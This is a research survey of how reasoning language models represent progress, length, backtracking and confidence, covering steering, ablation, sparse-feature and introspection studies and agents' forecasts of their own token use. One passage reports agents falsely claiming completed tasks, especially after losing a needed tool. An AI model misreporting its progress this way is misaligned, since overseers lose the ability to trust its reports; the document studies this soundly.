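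In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had versions of Llama-3.1-8B begin each step with "Step" and put a marker before the final answer. They computed a steering vector by taking the average activation just before the answer marker and subtracting the average just before the step markers. Adding this vector to five middle layers or the last five shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it lengthened the reasoning. Accuracy changed by only about a point at strengths up to 0.4. Above about 0.8, the model fell into loops, so the added length no longer came from more reasoning.

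Sun and colleagues interpret the direction as movement towards a region of activation space associated with finishing. But the activation just before a marker must contain the information the model needs to write it, so the vector may do little more than make the answer marker more likely than "Step", particularly in the last five layers. However, their probes transferred to solutions written without step markers, which suggests that the activations also contain more general information about the stage of the solution. Repeating the steering on those solutions would test whether this information affects length.

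### The progress helix

Rufail and colleagues propose a geometric mechanism that models could use to track their position in a chain of reasoning. They reduced the activations of Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models to a few dimensions and looked for repeating patterns across the chain. The strongest pattern completed exactly one turn from the start of the chain to the end. Its path grew larger from layer to layer, so the paths from different layers together formed an elliptical cone. The work appears to be public only as an abstract, which gives few numbers and describes no controls.

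The geometry alone is weak evidence of a progress signal. A Fourier analysis divides a path into waves that complete one, two, three or more cycles over its length, and a slow drift looks mostly like the one-cycle wave. For a quantity that rises in a straight line, the one-cycle wave accounts for 6/π², or 61%, of the variation. A token count would give this result, and so would a gradual change in vocabulary. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* adds that greater output length by itself changes the statistics of a path through activation space, so comparisons between chains have to correct for length.

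Rufail and colleagues also replaced the helix's natural path with an artificial one that turned at constant speed, which made the reasoning collapse. Their explanation is that the same part of activation space also holds numbers the model needs. If so, the collapse is weak evidence about how the model represents its progress.

In their most relevant experiment, they removed the attention heads that contributed most to the pattern. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Without these heads, the models wrote significantly longer outputs. The heads may help a model recognise when it is nearly finished, or removing them may cause general damage that makes the model ramble. To address this problem, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, compares its chosen heads with five random sets of the same size. The same comparison would make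 the helix result much stronger.

In the third intervention, the researchers projected the activations back onto a helix whose speed they had multiplied by γ. Changing γ controlled output length, and accuracy was highest at γ = 0.85. If the models used the angle as a clock and stopped after a full turn, output at this setting should be 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18 times as long. Checking whether length is proportional to 1/γ over a range of speeds would test this mechanism much better than showing only that length changes. The accuracy peak is harder to interpret without knowing how much accuracy varied between runs.

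### What removing or swapping the signal would add

Ablation comes closer than steering to testing whether a model relies on a signal, because it removes activity that the model itself produced. *ThinkEdit* (2025) does something similar in reasoning models. It finds the attention heads that drive short reasoning and edits their weights to remove the component of their output linked to it, which reduced overly short reasoning. The edit acts before the model chooses a word. The result suggests that the natural output of these heads helps determine length, but the removed component could represent a terse style as easily as an estimate of the work left.

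Ablating a progress or length direction by deleting the component along it also removes the component's average value, which shifts the activations by a constant amount. Replacing the component with its average avoids this shift but still removes the differences between tokens. If a model uses those differences to determine when to stop, it should then stop at less appropriate points, ending some traces before the answer is ready and continuing others for too long. A uniform shift in length would instead point to a bias. If nothing changes, the signal may be spread over several dimensions, as the character count was in Anthropic's line-breaking study.

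Patching would replace the progress reading at token 500 with the one from token 1,900:

h′₅₀₀ = h₅₀₀ + (v̂·h₁₉₀₀ − v̂·h₅₀₀) v̂

where v̂ is the progress direction scaled to length 1 and both activations come from the same trace. Unlike steering with a constant, this uses a value that occurred naturally, and the size of the push depends on how far apart the two readings are. Patching between two tokens with the same reading should do nothing.

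A patched model might stop sooner only because the patch changed its next word. Researchers can rule this out by holding the text fixed. They would patch a middle layer over a short stretch around token 500, feed the patched and unpatched models the same next 100 tokens, and compare the probability of the end-of-thinking token at the first natural stopping point after that. Since the text is identical, any difference must have come from the patched activations through attention. A vector added after the last attention layer can't produce such a difference. If patches from late in the trace raised the probability of stopping, patches from early in the trace lowered it, and random patches of the same size did neither, a bias on word choice could not explain the result. Merzouk and colleagues say ablation and patching are still needed to show that a model uses its length estimate.

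## Interventions on backtracking and on switching approach

Steering can also target single events in a trace, such as backtracking or dropping an approach. Researchers have found several directions that make a model backtrack more or less often. If the model uses those directions, its activations along them should also show when it is about to backtrack, but the evidence that they do is weaker.

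### A direction from before the backtrack

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built directions for several reasoning behaviours in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. They gave the models 500 tasks of ten kinds and had GPT-4o label the passages in each trace. A passage counted as backtracking if the model abandoned its current approach and explored another, so the label also covers switching approach.

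The backtracking direction is a difference in means, computed by subtracting the average activation over all the data from the average over backtracking passages, including the token just before each one. On 50 new tasks, adding the direction increased the share of text devoted to backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share. But because the averages include the passages themselves, the direction may partly encode the words that open them, such as "Wait".

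In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by taking activations from earlier in the text. They steered an 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model and measured the share of its words that were "wait" or "hmm". The best direction came from 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, and had a stronger effect than a direction taken from the backtrack itself.

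Ward and colleagues then ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and built a direction from its activations. This direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the one from the reasoning model and was about as effective at making the reasoning model backtrack. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. They conclude that the base model already represents something that reasoning training later connects to backtracking. However, their measure would miss backtracking if the base model returned to an earlier step without writing "wait" or "hmm".

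*From Emergence to Control* (2025) provides some support for the idea that the base model has the relevant information. Activations just before a reflection word formed a visibly separate group in a two-dimensional map, both in pretrained models and in models fine-tuned to reason. But such maps can exaggerate the separation between groups, and activations at the last token before "Wait" are likely to contain information about the next word anyway.

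### The surprising effect of noise

Ward and colleagues ran better controls than the studies of length directions did. They compared their backtracking direction with random noise, the average activation, an amplified copy of the current activation, and directions for deduction and for setting up a problem, and it had a much larger effect than any of these.

Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, and its text still seemed coherent to the researchers. Noise contains no information about backtracking, so it must act indirectly. It may disturb the computation enough to cause mistakes, which the model then tries to correct. A steering direction could work partly in the same way, without being a signal that the model normally uses.

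The researchers also checked whether the direction simply makes words such as "wait" more likely. They compared it with the model's output vectors for those words and found no such bias in the base model's direction at layer 10. This rules out only a direct effect on word choice, because the twenty or so later layers could still turn the direction into a bias towards those words.

A model that writes "Wait" more often doesn't necessarily revise more often. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), researchers inserted either "Wait," or the neutral word "Next," after a correct step and checked whether the model restated its last result with a different value. An Olmo 3 model trained by reinforcement learning did so no more often after "Wait," than after "Next," (a difference of −1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points). "Wait" can therefore appear without a revision following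 it, though the word may still be useful, since a careful recheck of a correct step should also leave the value alone.

The direction detected backtracking poorly. In sample traces, Ward and colleagues found it active at many tokens where no backtrack followed and inactive at some backtracks. They suggest it is one of several signals that together trigger a backtrack.

A simple example shows how a direction could be good for steering but bad for detection. Suppose a model backtracks when the sum of five independent, equally variable signals crosses a threshold. A large enough increase in any one signal will always cause a backtrack. But without intervention, each signal's correlation with the sum is only 1/√5, or about 0.45, so one signal alone is a poor predictor of backtracking.

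### Features that promote or suppress "wait"

If several signals trigger a backtrack, a method that separates an activation into many parts might find them. A sparse autoencoder does this by expressing each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, which lets researchers identify the features the models share and those that belong mainly to one.

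Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on the same distilled Llama model and its base model. They cut 620 traces just before the first "wait" and estimated each feature's contribution to the probability of that word,

mⱼ = P(wait) − P(wait | fⱼ = 0)

where fⱼ is the activity of feature j at the last token. They then studied the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

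The features that raised it were mostly active on words such as "wait" and "But". Adding many of them produced text like "WaitWait", so they may do little more than make the word more likely. The features that lowered it were more varied. In continuations of one trace about prime numbers, steering with these features made the model return to its original approach, express uncertainty or conclude.

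Troitskii and colleagues also steered four features, one at a time, during the first 100 tokens of answers to 100 mathematics problems. Three of the features suppress "wait". Steering each of these gave an accuracy of 79–84%, close to the original 81%, but lengthened the typical answer by 21–39%. Suppressing "wait" evidently doesn't always shorten reasoning, because the model can continue in other ways.

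They conclude that their features "predict" the word "wait". But every trace they used to select features ended just before that word, so those traces couldn't show how often the same features are active when the model continues without writing it.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, question whether such features represent reasoning. They selected sparse-autoencoder features that were much more active on reasoning text than on ordinary text, then added a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature to ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45–90% of the features. For the rest, a language model wrote ordinary text that activated the features and paraphrases of reasoning text that did not. No feature passed all the tests.

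They also give a mathematical reason why sparse features might favour words. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning is

h = av₁ + bg

where v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, spread over k − 1 other directions. A sparse autoencoder pays a penalty λ for each unit of feature activity. In this model, the penalty shrinks every component by λ/2 and removes those that are smaller than that.

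With a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and k = 101, the autoencoder shrinks the word cue from 1 to 0.8. The other hundred components, which carry the reasoning, have a typical size of only 0.1 each, so the autoencoder removes nearly all of them, and on average at most 5.4% of their combined squared size remains.

Inserting "Wait" into ordinary text might also lead a model to predict a correction, so even a genuine feature for reconsidering should activate. The paraphrase test is harder to dismiss because it changed only the wording and kept the reasoning the same. Ma and colleagues tested autoencoders rather than crosscoders and chose features differently from Troitskii and colleagues. Still, the features that produced "WaitWait" are the sort of word detectors Ma and colleagues warn about. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports autoencoder features for reflection and backtracking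 that can change how a model reasons. Steering alone can't show whether those features would pass the same tests.

### One answer, proposed eight times

If low confidence is part of why models recheck their answers, making a model more confident should make it backtrack less. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They focused on answer proposals, sentences where the model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop. They collected about 9,400 traces from three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, and used a language model to find the proposals.

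The average trace contained about eight proposals, but about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer. Traces with a single answer had somewhat fewer proposals, between 4.7 and 8.6 on average depending on the model, so in most of them the model returned to the same answer several times. These figures exclude traces that never reached a final answer, such as those where the model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens.

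The next word was a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" after 52–62% of proposals in the middle of a trace, depending on the model, but after at most 2% of last proposals. The probability of a backtracking word is therefore a rough measure of whether the model is about to continue reasoning or commit to its answer.

Cheng and colleagues computed two directions by difference in means. The commitment direction is the average activation at final proposals minus the average at earlier ones. For the confidence direction, they added a prompt after each proposal that made the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones.

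They steered with both directions on 500 new proposals. Each figure in the table is the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting the direction.

| Model | Backtracking probability, confidence direction | Backtracking probability, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
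| Qwen3 32B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The researchers built the confidence direction without using any information about backtracking, yet it changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did. The commitment direction, however, had little effect on stated confidence.

This asymmetry makes sense if confidence helps determine whether the model backtracks, while the commitment direction mainly affects which word comes next. The words most closely associated with each direction fit this explanation. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction runs from words like "questionable" to words like "flawless". The commitment direction has "However" and "But" at one end and, in Olmo 3, the first characters of the end-of-thinking token at the other. The two directions are nearly orthogonal (average cosine similarity 0.03),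 so they probably affect backtracking in different ways.

The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations. The first was that the confidence prompt only extracted the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word. A direction built from that probability steered backtracking more strongly than either of the other directions, with differences of 0.79 to 0.95, but had little effect on stated confidence. The second was that the confidence direction only tracked position in the trace, since confidence tends to rise as a trace goes on. When the researchers matched high- and low-confidence proposals by position, the difference in position shrank by 83%, but the new direction kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking.

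The failed reverse transfer is limited evidence because Cheng and colleagues tried to change stated confidence by adding the commitment direction at the end of the confidence prompt, after the model had already processed its own proposal. Adding the direction at the proposal and then asking for a rating would better test whether pushing the model towards committing also makes it more confident.

### What confidence steering does to a trace

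Changing the next word might have no lasting effect, so the researchers also steered continuously from a proposal onwards, at strengths that kept accuracy close to its original level. For proposals in the middle of a trace, adding the confidence direction shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average and reduced the number of later proposals by 4.2. Subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511 tokens and added 4.8 proposals.

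In one example, Olmo 3 reaches the correct answer of 107 on a competition problem. Without steering, it then reasons that an Olympiad problem may have a smaller answer and keeps reasoning. With steering, it writes "So I'll go with 107" and ends its reasoning.

Steering from the start of a trace is less safe, because an early doubt may be about a step that is wrong. Weak steering toward confidence shortened responses by 8–20%, but Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, or about six fewer correct answers in 120 attempts. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering shortened responses by only 3–10% but recovered most of the average loss in accuracy. The delay didn't help the DeepSeek model, which scored 63.3% on the same problems without steering, 60.8% with steering from the start and 58.3% with delayed steering.

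The researchers also tried rewriting the text. Adding a confident sentence after a proposal was better at making the model end its reasoning soon afterwards than a single push on the activations. A neutral sentence that repeated the answer had between two-fifths and two-thirds of the confident sentence's effect, so some of that effect came from the repetition. Steering was much better than adding text at preventing a backtracking word immediately after the proposal.

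*Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suppressing reflection was easier than inducing it, and that steering a model to reflect worked less well than instructing it to do so. A model can stop reflecting by giving its current answer, but to reflect usefully it must find something to correct. The extra tokens and proposals that Cheng and colleagues produced by lowering confidence are therefore not evidence of better checking.

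### Reading confidence without steering

Cheng and colleagues also measured how far activations lay along each direction without steering, using the test set, in which about half of the proposals were final. The table gives the rank correlation (ρ) between each measurement and whether the model committed to its answer. The figures in brackets are approximate AUROCs, calculated as 0.5 + ρ/√3, which assumes two groups of equal size.

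| Reading | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment direction | about 0.80 (0.96) | about 0.80 (0.96) | about 0.80 (0.96) |
| Confidence direction | 0.49 (0.78) | 0.64 (0.87) | 0.00 (0.50) |

The commitment direction separates the two kinds of proposal very well. But it is applied to the last token before the model continues or stops, when the next word is often "Wait" or "But". It may therefore detect little more than the next word, so the model's next-word probabilities would be the natural baseline.

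Stated confidence was much less informative. Its correlation with commitment was 0.15 across all proposals in the full data and 0.22 within individual traces. Because final proposals are a minority in that data, the highest possible correlation is between 0.57 and 0.59, but both figures are low even compared with that limit. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the pooled correlation was 0.01. The researchers also noticed that models sometimes stop without being confident, writing that they have spent long enough on the problem.

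The DeepSeek model shows most clearly that a direction can work for steering but not for prediction. Steering along its confidence direction could change the probability of backtracking by 0.74, but the projection of unsteered activations onto that direction gave no information about which proposals were final. The projection did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word at the same token, as it did in the other two models. The size of the steering vectors may explain part of the gap between steering and prediction, since the largest were as long as a typical activation vector and probably far larger than ordinary changes in confidence.

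Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a similar direction without asking the model about its confidence. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule for editing paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and learns whether each attempt is right. To get the direction, they took the first paragraph after the assistant works out the rule and subtracted the average activation before the text satisfies the rule from the average activation afterwards. The direction is meant to measure how well things are going.

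When Qwen3-8B solved AIME problems, its activations were lower on this axis in traces that backtracked than in those that didn't, including when the researchers compared the same stretches of traces. The activations also dropped sharply along the axis just before a backtrack. Pushing them up the axis reduced the share of traces with a backtrack, and pushing them down increased it.

The direction came from conversations about editing paragraphs, so it is unlikely to encode only the vocabulary of mathematical rechecks. This is the best evidence so far that backtracking partly reflects an internal sign of trouble. But the drop is an average over backtracks, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how often a similar drop occurs when the model continues without backtracking. Someone using the drop as a warning would need to know how often that happens.

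### Abandoning an approach

A model can recheck a calculation without switching approach, but most steering methods treat rechecking and switching as one behaviour. *SEAL* (2025) sorts stretches of reasoning by keyword into execution, reflection and transition, with "Alternatively" marking a transition. It then builds one steering direction by comparing execution with the other two combined. Steering a model towards execution should make it recheck less and switch less, so its behaviour can't show whether switching has a separate direction.

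Discouraging every switch can also keep a model on a line of reasoning that cannot lead to a solution. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B into trees that record which results the model has established and which lines of reasoning remain open. They used puzzles and planning tasks for which a program can check whether an abandoned line could still have led to a solution. Half of the switches they found by searching for words such as "alternatively" abandoned lines that could not have. A penalty on those words would therefore suppress justified switches about as often as it prevented underthinking.

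*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is meant to intervene more selectively. It detects words that signal a switch in approach, and a separate model scores the line of reasoning just before the switch. If the score is high, the system returns to that point and inserts a prompt to explore the idea further. For QwQ-32B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 79.5% to 86.7%, with slightly shorter responses.

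Zhang and colleagues say their scores are averages over 32 responses to each problem. But all ten of their method's scores on the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each, are multiples of 1/30. That would be very unlikely for such averages, so the scores may come from single runs, in which case some of the gains could be luck.

*SteadyThought* trains the model. It detects a switch in approach by marker words or by high uncertainty about the next word on both sides of a paragraph break. It then gives the model the question and the abandoned stretch of reasoning, blocks words such as "wait" and "but", and lets the model continue to an answer. If the answer is right, it trains the model to prefer that continuation to the original one.

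Average token use fell by 19–35% in four models, and average accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4 points. Although all the training problems were mathematical, the trained models also switched less on programming problems and used 16–24% fewer tokens. But a correct continuation doesn't prove that the abandoned idea was promising, because the model might have solved the problem without it. The gains also don't show that the model represents whether an approach is promising, since training could have just made it less likely to switch.

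Li and colleagues come closest to predicting when a model will drop a workable approach. They trained a classifier to separate steps where this happened from similar steps where it could have happened but didn't. On the 24 Game, where the solver combines numbers to make 24, the classifier's AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.81 for a classifier that used only the types of recent steps and their position. The most useful predictor was whether the model had verified its current result. The classifier separated the steps less well on the other two tasks.

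This classifier takes a tree built from the text as input, so its success isn't evidence about activations. Li and colleagues propose training a probe on activations, using the same labels, but haven't tested one. They cite work by Kortukov and colleagues (2026) on predicting the future behaviour of reasoning models, so such probes may already be feasible.

### Causing a turn and foreseeing one

An experimenter who steers a model chooses when to intervene and how strongly. A forecaster must pick out a few moments among many using only the model's natural activations. Suppose one sentence in twenty begins a backtrack, and a predictor raises an alarm before 80% of those sentences and 20% of the others. Only 17% of the alarms would be correct. Confidence could drop on average before backtracks and still give this many false alarms when used to predict them.

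How early a signal comes before a backtrack also matters. The jump in estimated remaining length that Merzouk and colleagues found came mostly at the word "Wait" itself, and the commitment direction works one token before the backtrack appears in the text. A signal 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack would give about a sentence of warning, but the direction Ward and colleagues derived from that window detected backtracking poorly.

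The window may still contain the information. A difference in means captures only one direction, and if several signals trigger a backtrack, a probe that combines them could do much better. Researchers could train such a probe on rollouts to predict the share of continuations from the same partial trace that backtrack within the next 50 tokens. They would then compare it with next-word probabilities and a text classifier at the same false-alarm rate. To show that it predicts changes of approach, they would also need to test it on switches that don't begin with a word like "Alternatively".

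## What models say about their own progress and cost

Users of commercial models can't access the models' activations, but they can ask a model how far along it is or how many tokens a task will take. An accurate answer is useful however the model produces it, but it is evidence about the model's internal estimates only if the answer depends on them.

### Training a model to print its progress

After testing the bucket probes, the researchers behind *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* trained the same three small models to print a percentage at intervals as they reason. They took mathematics traces written by DeepSeek-R1, split each into segments, and inserted a marker after every segment. The marker after segment i of n reads

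aᵢ = 100 × (|s₁| + … + |sᵢ|) / (|s₁| + … + |sₙ|)

where |sⱼ| is the length of segment j. If the segments have 200, 300, 400 and 100 tokens, the markers read 20, 50, 90 and 100. The models then learned to predict the annotated text, with tokens inside the markers counting five times as much as the rest.

Because the markers come at fairly regular intervals, a model can predict the next one from earlier markers without using the content of the reasoning. For example, if the last three markers read 10, 12 and 14, it can write 16. To discourage this, the researchers trained a second version of each model with some earlier markers masked at random. The chance of masking each marker rose from 0 to 0.5 during training.

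The masked Qwen3-4B did best, with a mean absolute error of 0.161 (16.1 percentage points) on mathematics and 0.157 on logic and spatial puzzles. Without masking, its errors were 0.231 and 0.193.

The table compares the masked models with two baselines, in percentage points. One is the clock used earlier to test the probes, which is based on average trace length. The other extrapolates from the model's previous report. For example, a report of 20% at token 400 implies a total of 2,000 tokens, so this baseline predicts 25% at token 500.

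| Model and problems | Model's reports | Clock | Previous report extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 16.2 | 23.8 | 16.8 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, mathematics | 21.8 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 28.1 | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, puzzles | 15.7 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, puzzles | 25.1 | 6.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, puzzles | 25.6 | 3.1 | 26.0 |

Qwen3-4B's reports are clearly more accurate than the clock on mathematics, but the clock is much more accurate on the puzzles. Using each task's median length instead of its mean reduces the clock's error for Qwen3-4B on the puzzles to 6.1 points. The model solved only 1.8% of the puzzles, so its reports on them mostly describe progress through failed attempts. DeepScaleR's result on mathematics is uncertain because the study's main results give a different error, 29.5 points, without explaining why.

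The previous-report baseline reuses the model's report from one segment earlier, so it will nearly match any estimate that changes slowly, including a good one. The near tie with this baseline is therefore only weak evidence against the model's reports. A more informative test deleted all earlier markers before the model wrote the next one. On 50 traces, the masked Qwen3-4B had an error of 16.7 points without its earlier reports and 17.5 with them. The model evidently doesn't need those reports, although it could still be using token position.

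A probe can sometimes read a model's progress more accurately than the model reports it. The researchers gave the original models the same traces with the markers removed, and applied a middle-layer probe wherever the unmasked model had printed a report. On traces above 16,000 tokens, the printed reports were off by 37.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 30.9 for Qwen3-0.6B, both more than twice the probe's error. For DeepScaleR, the reports were slightly more accurate than the probe, with an error of 30.1 points. These comparisons use only 30 to 40 traces per model.

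Training also affected how well the models solved problems. The table gives the models' average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and includes a control model trained on the same traces without markers.

| Model | Original | Trained without markers | With markers | With masked markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7% | 57.6% | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.0% | 46.9% | 43.6% | 43.8% |
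| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.0% | 26.1% | 21.6% | 27.4% |

Most of the loss also appears in the control, so it comes mainly from the additional training rather than the reports. The researchers suggest that the short training context of 2,048 tokens may be part of the cause.

### Asking coding agents for an estimate

An agent is a model that works through a task in many calls, using tools such as a file editor between them. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether coding agents can predict their own token use before they start. It tested eight models released in 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 500 real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

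Each agent could inspect the code and run existing tests, but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The prompt included one worked example. The researchers collected three estimates per task from each model and compared them with what the agents used when attempting the same tasks.

The highest correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for about 15% of the variance. Input tokens were generally harder to forecast because an agent resends its accumulated conversation with every call, so text it read early on counts again each time. All eight models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens, for which forecasts stayed low even when actual use reached the millions.

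The worked example may have anchored the forecasts, so Bai and colleagues also tested the models without it. Most models then failed to follow the instructions. In the two that did, correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21 and the underestimation got worse.

Developers had already rated, in three broad bands, how long each task would take a person, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.32 with token use. The two kinds of correlation aren't directly comparable, but the agents don't seem to have predicted token use much better than the coarse human ratings did, even though the agents would be doing the work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

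### Forecasting while the agent works

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared agents' forecasts with those of an outside predictor, both before a run and after each call. The predictor is a set of decision trees fitted to recorded runs. It uses the task description, token counts and tool results, but not the agent's activations.

TokenCast splits a run into segments and tracks how each one makes later calls more expensive. If segment A adds g_A tokens to the conversation and the next segment makes n_B calls, those calls read an extra

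n_B × g_A

tokens. Opening a 5,000-token file 20 calls before the end therefore adds 100,000 input tokens. A forecaster has to predict both how much the conversation will grow and how many calls will follow.

The table gives the average error, in thousands of tokens, on SWE-bench Verified tasks. The median guess is the number of tokens the same agent typically uses on other tasks. Forecasts made during the run are for the remaining tokens.

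| Agent | Before: median guess | Before: agent | Before: TokenCast | During: median guess | During: agent | During: TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 179 | 152 | 144 | 130 | 126 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 139 | 151 | 133 | 122 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193 | 164 | 158 | 151 | 132 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232 | 195 | 213 | 177 | 158 | 106 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 284 | 221 | 192 | 198 | 173 | 124 |
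| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 | 265 | 272 | 218 | 214 | 152 |

Before the run, the agents' forecasts were better than TokenCast's for three of the six models and worse for the other three. During the run, TokenCast's forecasts were 30–54% better than the median guess, while the agents' were 2–13% better, even though the agents could see the record of their work so far.

The comparison favours TokenCast because it learned from thousands of recorded runs, while the agents had no record of what similar tasks had cost. This may also explain some of the agents' overconfidence. At the start of repeated tasks, their 90% ranges contained the actual cost 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for TokenCast's wider ranges.

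### Reporting the stage of a task

A model might be able to track roughly where it is in a task even if it can't count tokens. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) asked models acting as customer-service agents to end each message with a tag for the current stage, then checked the tags against the state of the simulated system. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 were right more than 90% of the time before acting and about 88% after finishing, but only 6–12% midway. Their wrong tags mostly named a stage that had already passed. After the researchers stripped formatting that their parser rejected, the newer GPT-6 Astra was right every time midway but only 48% of the time after finishing.

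Models can make such errors even when they have the information. In a second, scripted test, Wang and colleagues told models the true stage, but this generally didn't close the gap. Many models left out the report or called a tool instead. Similarly, Lugoloobi and Russell found that models struggle to state how difficult a problem is for humans, even though probes can read this from the models' activations.

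A model's reports of its progress can also change while the progress itself stays the same. When Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some models may have meant that their own part was over, which would be reasonable.

### An accurate report without introspection

A model could forecast its own reasoning perfectly without introspection, that is, without drawing on its internal state. Someone who has seen many reasoning traces can guess that a competition problem will take longer than a school exercise, and a model can make the same guess about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) therefore requires an introspective report to have "privileged access", meaning that it draws on something inside the model that nobody could get from the input.

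*Scout Before You Route* (2026) predicted quite well what other models' answers would cost, using the activations of one small model that had read the prompt. The small model has no access to the larger ones, so the predictions must rely on properties of the problem.

Models' estimates of their own speed look like guesses of this kind. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks. GPT-5 typically overestimated by a factor of six, and its answers often resembled the time a person would take. In 11 pairs where the task labelled harder finished sooner, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task only twice. This suggests that it relied on apparent difficulty, but the evidence is thin because if all four models guessed at random, at least one would do this badly about one time in eight. A model also can't observe how fast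 its hardware runs, so it could estimate the work well and still convert it badly into seconds.

A model's forecast of how long it will reason can be accurate because the model adjusts its reasoning to match the forecast. This effect is probably limited, since models often miss length targets set by users. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens of reasoning when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024.

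One test of privileged access is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same information does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed results from such comparisons. Binder and colleagues found an advantage for models trained to predict their own behaviour, while Song and colleagues found none for judgments about language. The comparison between TokenCast and the agents doesn't show whether models have privileged access to their own token use, because the two had different information.

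### Changing the estimate and asking again

A more direct test is to alter the internal estimate and see whether the report changes with it. Correlations can't replace this test, because a model's activations are themselves computed from the text. Let x be the text so far, e the internal estimate and R the reported progress. The quantity to measure is

Δ = E[R | x, do(e = e₁)] − E[R | x, do(e = e₀)]

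where "do" means that the experimenter sets the estimate directly and leaves the text alone. If the model infers its progress from the text by some other route, Δ is zero. If the report depends on e, changing the estimate from 25% to 75% should raise the reported figure.

Keeping the text fixed matters because steering may otherwise make a model write "Therefore", and anyone could infer from that word that it was nearly done. Steering could also make large numbers more likely whatever the question. Researchers could check for this by asking some copies of the model what percentage is done and others what percentage is left. A changed estimate should move the two answers in opposite directions, while a bias toward large numbers would raise both. Steering with random directions of the same size should do neither.

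Two studies have each done part of this experiment. Merzouk and colleagues found a direction that changes answer length, but did not ask the model for a forecast. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues studied models that report progress, without altering the activations behind the reports.

### Introspection experiments that come close

The closest experiment is about single neurons, whose activity researchers can both measure and set. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to read a text and then report how active a particular neuron had been at a particular word. They tested the reports on the neuron's natural activity values and on values they had substituted.

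| Reports of natural values | Reports of substituted values | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The report reads the neuron |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The report uses something correlated with the neuron |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The model detects an anomaly but can't read the natural value |

Ordinary training usually gave the result in the second row, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. The reports correlated well with natural values, but substituting the values of late-layer neurons at words well before the question hardly changed the reports. Adding substituted values to the training fixed most of this and also improved reports of natural values, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

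The progress-reporting models received only ordinary training, on percentages calculated from finished traces. That training did not require them to use an internal estimate, so causal bypass is a serious possibility even for Qwen3-4B's accurate reports.

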